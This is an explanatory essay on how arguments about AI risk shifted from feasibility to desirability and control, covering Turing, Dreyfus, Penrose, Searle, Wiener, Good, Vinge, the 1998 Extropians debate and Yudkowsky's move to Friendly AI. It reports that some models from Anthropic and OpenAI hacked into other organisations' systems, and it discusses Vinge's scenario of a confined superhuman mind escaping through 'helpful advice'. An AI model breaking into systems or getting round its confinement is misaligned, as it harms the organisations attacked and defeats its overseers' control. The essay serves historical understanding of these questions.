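# How arguments about AI risk moved from whether advanced AI is possible to whether it is wanted and controllable

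## Four questions about thinking machines, and how they were argued before 1990

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the project of getting machines to do what takes intelligence in people. Most arguments about its dangers concern two advanced forms: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which far exceeds the best people in nearly all of them. For decades the usual answer to people who worried about such machines was that nobody could build them, or not for a very long time. By late 2026 most of the dispute is about whether they are wanted and controllable. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, both called for slower development. The Associated Press story on their warnings, published by ABC11 as *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), is mainly about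 whether AI could escape human control. It traces that worry to two mathematicians, Alan Turing in 1951 and Norbert Wiener less than a decade later.

It helps to split the dispute into four questions:

- Can anyone build it? To answer no, whether in principle or for the methods in use, is a *feasibility doubt*.
- When? Someone who thinks such machines possible but too distant to matter now has a *timing doubt*.
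- Would it be good, and for whom? Disagreement over this, and so over whether anyone should build it, is a *desirability dispute*.
- Could people direct it, correct it or stop it? Disagreement over this is a *control dispute*.

Someone who is sure that the answer to the first question is "no" can skip the other three. That makes doubt about feasibility easy to hold but risky, because a person who turns out to be wrong will have done no work on the other questions. Doubt about timing only postpones the questions of whether thinking machines would be good and whether people could control them. The fact that a machine would be terrible is no evidence that it is impossible, just as the horror of the hydrogen bomb was no evidence against nuclear fusion. People do reason this way, though, as Turing pointed out in 1950.

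### Turing's objectors

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, swapped the question "Can machines think?" for a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough to leave an average interrogator no more than a 70 per cent chance of guessing right after five minutes. (No program managed it by 2000. Language models have since.)

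He then considered nine varied objections. One rests on telepathy, for which Turing thought the statistical evidence overwhelming. Another, which he named "Heads in the Sand", was that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". He thought this needed consolation more than refutation. He wrote that people seldom put it so openly, but that it was probably strong among intellectuals, who prize thinking and base their belief in human superiority on it. The objection presented a fear about consequences as a doubt about possibility. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) still lists "Heads in the Sand" under bias in a catalogue of objections to worrying about AI. But showing that someone has a motive for believing that machines can't think doesn't show that machines can.

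Ada Lovelace raised the objection that mattered most for later arguments. She wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". This can be read as a doubt about feasibility, that machines can't originate anything, or as reassurance about control, that they will never do anything people didn't order. Turing answered that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency". He also doubted that anyone should write a thinking program out by hand, which he reckoned might take sixty workers fifty years, and proposed writing something like a child's mind and then teaching it. This got around the doubt about feasibility but gave up the reassurance about control, because, as he wrote, the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

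Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered the 1950 paper as "propaganda" meant to get philosophers, mathematicians and scientists to take machine intelligence seriously, which may be why Turing wrote so little there about its consequences. Turing (1951) was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

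### Doubts about behaviour, and doubts about understanding

The best-known doubts about feasibility came later, from Hubert Dreyfus, Roger Penrose and John Searle. People often cite them together, but the three deny different things.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill is mostly tacit, meaning that people have it without being able to spell it out. AI researchers at the time wrote programs that stored facts and applied rules to them. But a rule fits only some circumstances, and recognising those circumstances takes a judgment about what is relevant. If a second rule supplies that judgment, it needs a third rule for the same reason, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and lifelong familiarity with the world let them see what matters in a situation without applying rules. A program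 that manipulates explicit facts has nothing like this, so he expected it to fail outside tidy, artificial tasks.

Turing had addressed a cruder version of this argument, which held that no set of rules could tell people what to do in every case, such as when a faulty traffic light shows red and green together. He agreed that nobody could write such rules of conduct. But he distinguished these from laws of behaviour, the regularities that a body follows without consulting them, and he didn't see how anyone could show that no such laws existed. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to work out the program from its outputs.

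That leaves open the possibility of a machine that has the skill without being given explicit rules. Today's AI models get their abilities from training, and those abilities extend beyond tidy, artificial tasks. ABC11 reports that in July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their models had hacked into other organisations' systems. Dreyfus was largely right about the method of his day. His argument has failed as a case against machines in general, though part of it survives in current doubts about language models.

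Penrose, a mathematical physicist, relied on logic. *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Take a formal system F, meaning a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems, and let it be strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G(F), which amounts to the claim that F cannot prove G(F). Suppose that F proves only truths. Then F cannot prove G(F), because in doing so it would have proved a falsehood. So G(F) is true, and F can't prove it. Now suppose that some computer could do everything a mathematician does. Its program would amount to some system F. But the mathematician can follow the reasoning just given and see that G(F) is true, which is more than the computer can do. Penrose concluded that mathematical understanding is not computation, and he looked for its source in physics that nobody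 has yet discovered. (The philosopher J. R. Lucas had argued along similar lines in 1961.)

The weak step is the claim that a mathematician can "see" that G(F) is true. She can see this only if she already knows that F never proves a falsehood, and she would have no way of knowing that for a system complicated enough to describe a mathematician. Turing had answered the Gödel objection in 1950, and his replies are still much of the case against it: nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, people often give wrong answers themselves, and a person who catches one machine out on its own critical question has not beaten all machines at once, since another machine may be able to answer it. Programs that prove new theorems do not refute Penrose's logic, because their proofs may never require G(F). But they do remove the consequence that made the argument matter here, a limit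 on what computers could achieve in mathematics.

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story never says.

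Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in what they know to be a story and some questions, and he follows the rules and passes back symbols that they take for answers. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the case rests on two claims, that brains cause minds and that syntax (the handling of symbols by shape) doesn't suffice for semantics (what the symbols mean).

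At Berkeley, Searle heard the reply that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that something else in the man would understand Chinese without his being able to detect it. Searle says this assumes what they need to prove, and philosophers have not settled the dispute.

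The question of risk may not depend on whether Searle is right, because he grants from the outset that the room's answers are perfect. He accepts "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, and he holds that a machine can think if it has the causal powers of a brain. Nothing in his argument limits what a program can *do*. A room that produces flawless Chinese could also produce a flawless plan for a fraud. A capable machine therefore wouldn't refute his argument, which also gives no reason to fear such a machine less. The same is true of the objection from Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quotes as refusing in 1949 to accept that machine equals brain until a machine wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Dreyfus and Penrose did set limits on what machines could do, so their claims could be tested against evidence.

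The two kinds of doubt are easy to confuse. Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 paper made the idea of a technological "Singularity" famous, cited Penrose and Searle together as opponents of machine sapience. Yampolskiy groups "AI Can't be Conscious" with "Superintelligence is Impossible" as technical objections, though only the second, if true, would remove the danger. Searle's doubt bears instead on the third question, because a future that belonged to machines would be worth much less if the machines were not conscious.

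### Warnings that took success for granted

Other writers never doubted that thinking machines would be built. They wrote in the same decades as the doubters, and some wrote earlier, so what changed by 2026 was the weight people gave to each kind of argument. The fear was also discussed outside specialist circles. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) told the readers of *Fortune* that it had haunted the human race since its beginnings.

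Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had already warned in 1949 that each degree of independence given to a machine was "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes" (quoted in Vice). He made the full argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which begins with the Lovelace view that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in. He wrote that people took this to mean machines must stay subject to their makers, and so dismissed the danger. His counterexample was a checkers (draughts) program that adjusted its strategy from the record of past games. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

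Wiener's argument then depends on speed. People steer by seeing what is happening and correcting it. A machine that acts faster than they can follow may finish before they know anything needs correcting, and an off switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to use it. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from war games wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concludes that if people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they must make certain beforehand that the goal they give it is what they actually want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". In most of his 1960 examples, the trouble is that the machine pursues the objective it was given, whereas ABC11 describes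 him as warning that machines would pursue their own.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the company's checkers program, disagreed with Wiener in print within months. He argued that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". The two men agreed about feasibility but disagreed about control. Samuel's argument is the weaker one, because Wiener's doesn't need the machine to have a will. In the bottle factory example, the owner goes bankrupt even though every intention is human.

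The statistician I. J. Good (1959) reasoned in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". His better-known paper grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, a feedback loop that Good named the "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention that people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under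 control.

Much depends on that proviso, and the argument doesn't say how long each round of improvement would take. Good thought such a machine was feasible and possibly fatal, but also urgently needed. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by declaring that human survival depends on building one early.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, raised a moral objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, described it as a book about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum based this objection on a distinction between deciding, which is calculation and can be programmed, and choosing,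 which takes judgment and so belongs to people.

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book and gave as its first main point that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quoted page 210 of the book, where he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. That intelligence would be alien to ours in some human affairs, because a computer cannot grow up as a person does, but this did not limit its reasoning power. McCarthy also couldn't see what was wrong with a computer psychotherapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy "cures" people too, and that a patient treated by a machine would learn to see himself as an object. He allowed that one might disagree, and evidence about what happens to patients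 could count against his claim. The objection still stands despite better computers, since it never depended on what machines are unable to do. McCarthy had turned Weizenbaum's "should not" into "cannot" and argued against that, making the same substitution that Turing's objectors had made to comfort themselves.

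## Vinge's 1993 paper and the Extropians' debate of 1998

Weizenbaum had asked which tasks people ought to keep for themselves. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which influenced much of the argument of the 1990s, barely raises that question, because Vernor Vinge thought competition would settle it. Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In March 1993 he told a NASA symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In the paper, he named this event the Singularity, a point where old models of the world fail "and a new reality rules".

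Vinge argued that trends in hardware made superhuman intelligence likely by 2030. If it was possible, he reasoned, rivalry would bring it about whatever governments decided, and nobody would be able to confine it once it existed. He concluded that the outcome could be "pretty bad".

### From faster computers to superhuman ones

Vinge wrote that most controversy in AI still concerned whether people could "create human equivalence in a machine". He had little doubt that, if they could, machines smarter than people would soon follow. He also listed three other routes to superhuman intelligence. Computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might link themselves so closely to computers that they counted as superhuman, and biologists might improve the human brain. He was more confident because there were several routes, and an argument that ruled out one might not rule out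 the others.

All but the biological route relied on better hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Nobody knew how much computing a brain does, so nobody knew how far the hardware had to go. In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. A minority there thought that the largest computers were at most a thousand times less powerful than the brain. Most agreed with Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the largest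 computers might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

These figures are easier to compare as dates. If computers double in power every 18 months, as in a common version of Moore's law, closing a G-fold gap takes 1.5 × log₂ G years.

| Estimate in 1992 | Gap | Doublings | Years | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic minority | up to 1,000 | 10 | 15 | by 2007 |
| Moravec, early end | about 100 | 7 | 10 | 2002 |
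| Moravec, late end | about 100 million | 27 | 40 | 2032 |
| Pessimistic minority | up to 10 billion | 33 | 50 | by 2042 |

If hardware kept improving at a steady rate, even a ten-billionfold gap would only mean a delay. Vinge thought it might mean "never", because he doubted the trend could continue by itself. Better chips need increasingly complicated design work, which people would have to automate. If brains were vastly more powerful than computers, or if Penrose or Searle was right about machine minds, the automation would fail and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would have some very powerful machines but would be unable to improve them further. Vinge said people should expect to see this if he was wrong.

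Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by comparing the retina with robot vision programs that did the same job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. The programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 trillion. The best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few trillion.

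This method avoids the question of what goes on inside a neuron, but it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as the retina does. The estimate also depends a good deal on the choice of scale. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled putting the brain at one trillion operations per second in 1974 and at ten trillion in the 1980s. He reached 100 trillion in the 1990s by scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. If computing power doubles every 18 months, each tenfold increase in the estimate delays human equivalence by about five years. His predicted dates also moved later. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he had thought human equivalence possible "perhaps by the next decade". Twenty years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he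 expected the hardware to reach cheap machines in the 2020s.

AI needs suitable software as well as fast hardware. McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec replied that McCarthy's generation had tried to reproduce only conscious thought, when most human skill is unconscious and takes enormous amounts of computing and knowledge. Dreyfus had said something similar about tacit skill, but Moravec took it to mean that AI needed a bigger computer. Hanson and Moravec (1998) argued over whether computing power really drives progress. Robin Hanson, an economist, asked whether the field would then advance faster if somebody gave supercomputers to a few researchers and fired the rest. Vinge was more cautious than Moravec. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought machines would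 probably not think until hardware was much more powerful than the brain.

### "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will"

Vinge argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He reasoned that advances in automation bring such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". His argument leaves open whether superhuman intelligence would be good, but implies that the answer would not affect whether people built it.

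Besides a large advantage, the argument requires somebody who can break the ban without being stopped and who expects to gain by it. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because a builder who expects to lose control of the machine has little reason to want to be first. Vinge could answer that builders in a race will not expect to lose control of their own machines. He later described such a race, in which two states run military programs and each is convinced that the first to reach superhuman intelligence will win permanently. They spy on each other with ever better technology until, in the final hours, they take very big risks. Vinge thought that this "might be a real extinction event".

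Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* popularized nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), agreed that superhuman machines were coming and threatened people's position. But he argued that people could surround the machines with rules or physical barriers, examine what they produced and use it safely. The idea is most promising when an answer is much easier to check than to find, as with a mathematical proof.

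Vinge thought that confining a superhuman machine could not work. He compared it to a person locked in a house with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that each minute of theirs gives the prisoner nearly two years. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Vinge called a human-like mind running fast only "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, as different from ours as ours is from a dog's, and a dog's mind would not reach human insight however fast it ran. He also argued that any built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competitors would build the more dangerous kind.

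Vinge's story of the house shows that the prisoner has time to plan, but not that a workable plan exists. Masters who refused any advice they couldn't check might hold their prisoner indefinitely, but they would lose much of the benefit they built it for, and a less careful rival would gain it. So Vinge's case against confinement depends on competition almost as much as his case against rules does. Even if Drexler's method worked in one cautious laboratory, it could fail in a world with many.

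Vinge thought human extinction could follow, and that it might not be the scariest possibility, given how people treat animals. He had hoped that using computers to amplify human intelligence would be safer, but he feared that this would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of deadly competition had shaped people, he argued, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder. He thought people could choose only the starting conditions, as with the small push that sets off an avalanche.

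### Thirteen comments

Vinge's idea most excited transhumanists, who favour using technology to exceed human biological limits, and especially the Extropians, their main group in the 1990s. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that conversations about the idea ranged too widely to test it. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to each, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' email list. Good, Drexler, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were among those who did not comment. The thirteen were mostly enthusiasts for the future, so their views are weak evidence of what scientists in general believed.

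Sorted by what they disputed, with some people counted twice, the comments come out roughly like this:

- **Possibility:** none of the thirteen denied that machines could match people. Alexander Chislenko came closest, warning that without better design methods, more computing power would yield only very fast insects.
- **Speed:** six doubted a sudden runaway (Gregory Benford, Chislenko, Hanson, Peter McCluskey, Max More and Anders Sandberg).
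- **Predictability:** four rejected the claim that people could know nothing about a world with superhuman minds in it (Nick Bostrom, Hanson, Michael Nielsen and Damien Sullivan).
- **Value:** nobody argued against the Singularity as such. David Brin, Damien Broderick and Eliezer Yudkowsky all welcomed it, though Brin said that much depended on which kind people got.

Almost none of the doubts raised here concern feasibility, one of the four questions. The disputes about speed and predictability bear mainly on control. Wiener had already tied speed to control, and people can't steer something whose results they can't foresee. Vinge himself noticed that the most frequent objection had changed. In his earlier conversations, it had been that nobody could make human-equivalent minds, whereas these commentators objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

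Nobody had argued for failure, so Vinge did. He imagined a law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computing power would then add a fixed amount of usefulness, and every attempt at a really complex system would collapse. If programmers kept to deterministic software engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic, "biological" methods for their largest systems, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years animals might be the best description of the most powerful systems. In *Singularity*, a post to the list, Vinge (1998) ranked failure to manage complexity as the second most likely outcome, behind a "very hard takeoff", meaning a sudden leap to superhuman intelligence.

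### Hanson and More against the runaway

Hanson objected on economic grounds. Some people pictured Good's intelligence explosion as an engineer making herself 1 per cent smarter again and again, each time sooner than the last. This works only if each improvement is no harder than the last, and Hanson thought that people usually make the easy improvements first. Average IQ scores had risen steadily over the century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers much "smarter", yet Moore's law had not sped up, because their design problems had become harder too. He added that a one-time fall in the cost of thinking should produce a one-time jump in output rather than permanently faster growth.

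The clearest version of the opposing case came from Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist, in an essay that Hanson quoted on the list. Yudkowsky supposed that computers as capable as human researchers take two years to double computer speeds. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. The doubling times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), at which point computing power is infinite. Hanson answered, in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), that the number of people had tripled since 1930 without hardware improving proportionally faster, and that he wouldn't expect twice as many researchers to halve the doubling time.

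Their arguments differ in how much research each doubling of speed needs. Suppose each needs r times as much as the one before. Since the researchers' speed also doubles, each round takes r/2 times as long as the last. With r = 1 the series ends in four years, as in Yudkowsky's example, and with r = 1.5 it ends in eight. With r = 2 every round takes two years and growth is ordinary exponential growth, and above 2 progress slows down. Hanson had good reason to think that r was more than 1, but his examples don't show that it was 2 or more. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the scenario as an illustration. He said it left out the most important thing, machines that think better and not just faster, though nobody on the list had a way to measure that.

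Hal Finney, a programmer, suggested that computers had not yet sped up the economy because they still did only a small share of the world's thinking. Hanson allowed that if computers came to dominate it, the economy might double every two years or so, but he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Doubling every two years means growth of about 41 per cent a year, so the "gradual" change the sceptics expected could still be very fast by ordinary standards.

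More, a philosopher who led the Extropians, had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that it would quickly produce a greater intelligence. Billions of human-level intelligences already existed, he argued, and they had not yet worked out how to make one. Even a superintelligence would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before much improvement in productivity appeared. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His comparison with existing humans is weaker than his argument about delays, because a program that equals one good researcher can be copied, unlike a human researcher. Copying would not remove the delays from experiments and institutions.

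### What could anyone know or want?

Bostrom, a philosopher, saw a practical problem with the idea that the future is unknowable. If people can't predict what their actions will lead to, they have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well. He thought they could predict quite a lot, because a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it unless they made a serious mistake. Intelligence alone wouldn't make it revolt in favour of a worthier goal. It might want only to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, although he couldn't see why anyone would build such a thing.

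Others disputed Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish. Hanson thought that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't handle abstractions at all. Since people can, he thought they could understand at least the general nature of a smarter mind. Sullivan thought the gap was more like the one between a large computer and a small one than the one between a computer and a wristwatch. Finney observed that even butterflies predict people well enough to avoid them. These replies make some prediction plausible, but knowing only as much as a butterfly does would hardly help people stay in control. Vinge kept his intuition but admitted that he had no "killer argument", and settled for the weaker claim that progress would be less understandable than in the past.

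By the end of the debate, Hanson was exasperated. He thought Vinge now seemed to mean little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and would not defend his dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast change would come. The complaint was fair as far as precision went, but Vinge was frank about the appeal of his idea. When Yudkowsky argued that the Singularity was both good and inevitable, Vinge admitted that he wanted to agree, then noted that many of the most successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true.

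### Vinge's forecasts in December 2026

The thirty years in Vinge's abstract ended in 2023, but the range of dates he gave runs to 2030. Vinge (2010) reviewed his dates in *The Technological Singularity* and kept them. AI models now outperform experts at many intellectual tasks and do a growing share of the research on their successors, though they have yet to surpass people at nearly everything. His forecast is still undecided, but it looks far better than it did to most of his critics in 1993.

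A leveling off in hardware in the early 2000s would have counted against Vinge, but it did not happen. By 2010 the largest computers performed a thousand trillion operations per second, ten times Moravec's figure for the brain, yet no machine came near human-level intelligence. Moravec was roughly right about hardware, but if he thought it would be enough, he was wrong. Vinge correctly warned that software would lag. His hint about biological methods was also right, since trained neural networks, which their makers cannot fully explain, eventually closed much of the gap.

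AI progress has been quick, but it has taken years rather than the "month or two (or a day or two)" that Vinge imagined, and world output still grows by a few per cent a year. So far this resembles More's surge, but it doesn't refute Vinge, who was describing what happens after machines surpass people.

Vinge's argument about confinement has only been tested indirectly, because companies mostly didn't try to confine their models. They connected them to the internet and to millions of customers to make money. This supports his argument about competition more than his story of the clever prisoner. But the break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 show that a model can get past other people's defences without being superhuman.

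The claim that "if it can happen, it will" remains unproven. The heads of both companies have called for slower development while continuing to compete, much as Vinge would have predicted. But no major government has yet tried the kind of ban he said would fail.

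## Would a smarter machine also be a better one? Yudkowsky's change of mind, 1996 to 2002

Yudkowsky had been an enthusiast for about two years when he told Vinge in 1998 that the Singularity was both good and inevitable. He had found the idea in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*, and he recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) that he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading it, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity", which he announced in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996) along with an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By about 2002 he had concluded that his plan would have wiped out humanity.

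### The argument for hurrying

Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence built quickly because he trusted it to know what was right. He explained this trust in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, one of several 2008 posts about his earlier mistakes. He had worked out his own ethics by thinking, and nobody can explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee, so it had seemed obvious to him that greater intelligence would bring greater morality.

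The earliest copy of the 1996 essay that one reader could find, according to a comment on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, was a version updated in 2000. But Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, set out much of the reasoning that December, and *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* gives the fuller form it had reached by 1997. Together they come to this:

1. Most goals serve further goals. The chain ends in drives that come from evolution or upbringing, and nothing justifies those.
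2. A mind far smarter than ours would question all its goals and look for one that justifies itself. If that goal exists, it is the same for everyone.
3. Having found this goal, the mind would act on it, even against goals its makers had built in.
4. If no such goal exists, nothing is right or wrong, so building a superintelligence is no worse than doing anything else.
5. People have failed to find the goal in 2,500 years of philosophy.
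6. So people should build a superintelligence, and soon.

The fourth step uses decision theory. Let p be the probability that life has an objective meaning, and let G be the value of building a superintelligence if it does. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of building is then p × G + (1 − p) × 0, or pG. Whether this is positive depends only on G, so Yudkowsky thought he could ignore the possibility that life was meaningless. If it was, he wrote in 1996, he didn't care "if we get ground up for spare atoms".

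The argument also made precautions look harmful. If a superintelligence would find the right goal by itself, built-in rules could only get in its way, and Yudkowsky warned that they might backfire badly.

### How the argument came apart

Yudkowsky first gave up the assumption that a moral machine would be safe for people. In *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he admitted that he had called superintelligences ethical with no idea what the word meant. He wrote that the ultimate good might require turning humanity into raw material, and that if superintelligences needed atoms and didn't value humans, "we're dead". He still believed that they would do what was right, and still called giving them human-chosen goals "incredibly dangerous".

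Yudkowsky's next doubt came in 2000, as he recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on AI, was presumably one of them. For Atkins, the second term in the sum is not zero. If L is the value to him of being killed, the expected value is pG + (1 − p)L. If p is 0.9, G is 10 and L is −100, the total is 9 − 10, or −1, so a one-in-ten chance that there is no objective morality is enough to reverse the conclusion.

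Yudkowsky treated this as a small problem to fix. He began working out how to give an AI a fallback morality in case it found none for itself, and the result was a nearly book-length plan, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Its abstract distinguishes the task of creating a mind from the question of "whether the creation of this mind will benefit the world". By "Friendly" he meant roughly what people would recognise as benevolent. He argued that if 95 per cent of people agreed that an AI shouldn't exterminate humanity, the programmers had at least one definite target.

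Yudkowsky replied to readers who feared that an AI would put its own goals first, "What goals? Where would these goals come from?" Selfishness in humans is a complicated product of evolution, and he thought it was no more likely to appear by itself in a program than a pizza was to grow on a palm tree. He used this argument to dismiss stories of resentful robots, but it works just as well against his earlier hope. Kindness is also a complicated product of evolution, so somebody would have to build it into the AI. If they succeeded, they wouldn't need to stop the AI from rewriting itself. Yudkowsky compared it to Gandhi, who was free to become evil but didn't want to because he cared about people.

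At first this barely changed his plans. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he recalled treating Friendly AI as a contingency plan while he was still in a hurry to start coding. The final break, described in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any thought. He compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and arrived at the general idea of an optimization process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

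An AI of this kind uses a model to predict the outcome of each action and a utility function to score those outcomes, then takes the action with the best predicted score. Someone could replace the utility function without making the model any less accurate, and nothing in this structure makes the AI prefer outcomes that people would like. Yudkowsky now realized that his 1997 design would have killed everyone for no purpose and filled the universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

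He traced the mistake to an assumption he hadn't noticed making, that what people mean by "right" is the same thing as a reason that would compel any mind. But there may be no such reason, and what people mean by "right" may move only minds that already care about it.

Yudkowsky wrote these accounts of his own errors years later, and he admitted he was unsure of the order of events and even the year. One commenter remembered the change happening about a year earlier. The documents from 1996, 1998 and 2001 confirm his original view and the direction in which it was changing.

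### A wider move, and people who stayed put

Other transhumanists were also paying more attention to danger. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) examines mainly American sources from the 1960s onward on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and superintelligence. Some transhumanists relied on the unlimited liberty of technologically enhanced individuals to bring about the posthuman future, some on the market, and some on adding up everyone's interests over the long term. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, also by Taillandier, describes visions ranging from utopias to warnings of catastrophe, including the project of reducing existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation survive.

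Yudkowsky's case suggests that the two ends of this range are closer than they look. He never stopped wanting a superintelligence, and his hopes had always been enormous, but he no longer believed that intelligence alone would fulfill them. *Creating Friendly AI* says that success could have arbitrarily large benefits and that failure could do arbitrarily large harm, so someone who expects more from the future also has more to fear from a mistake.

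The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil did not change his mind as Yudkowsky did. In a 2007 book, J. Storrs Hall noted that Kurzweil was less worried than the Singularity Institute because he expected neuroscience to lead to AIs that were essentially human in character. Kurzweil still sounded cheerful in 2024. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he told an audience at the South by Southwest festival that year that some of them would "absolutely" live for five hundred years. That forecast is about medicine and doesn't answer the argument that changed Yudkowsky's mind.

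### Bostrom's thesis

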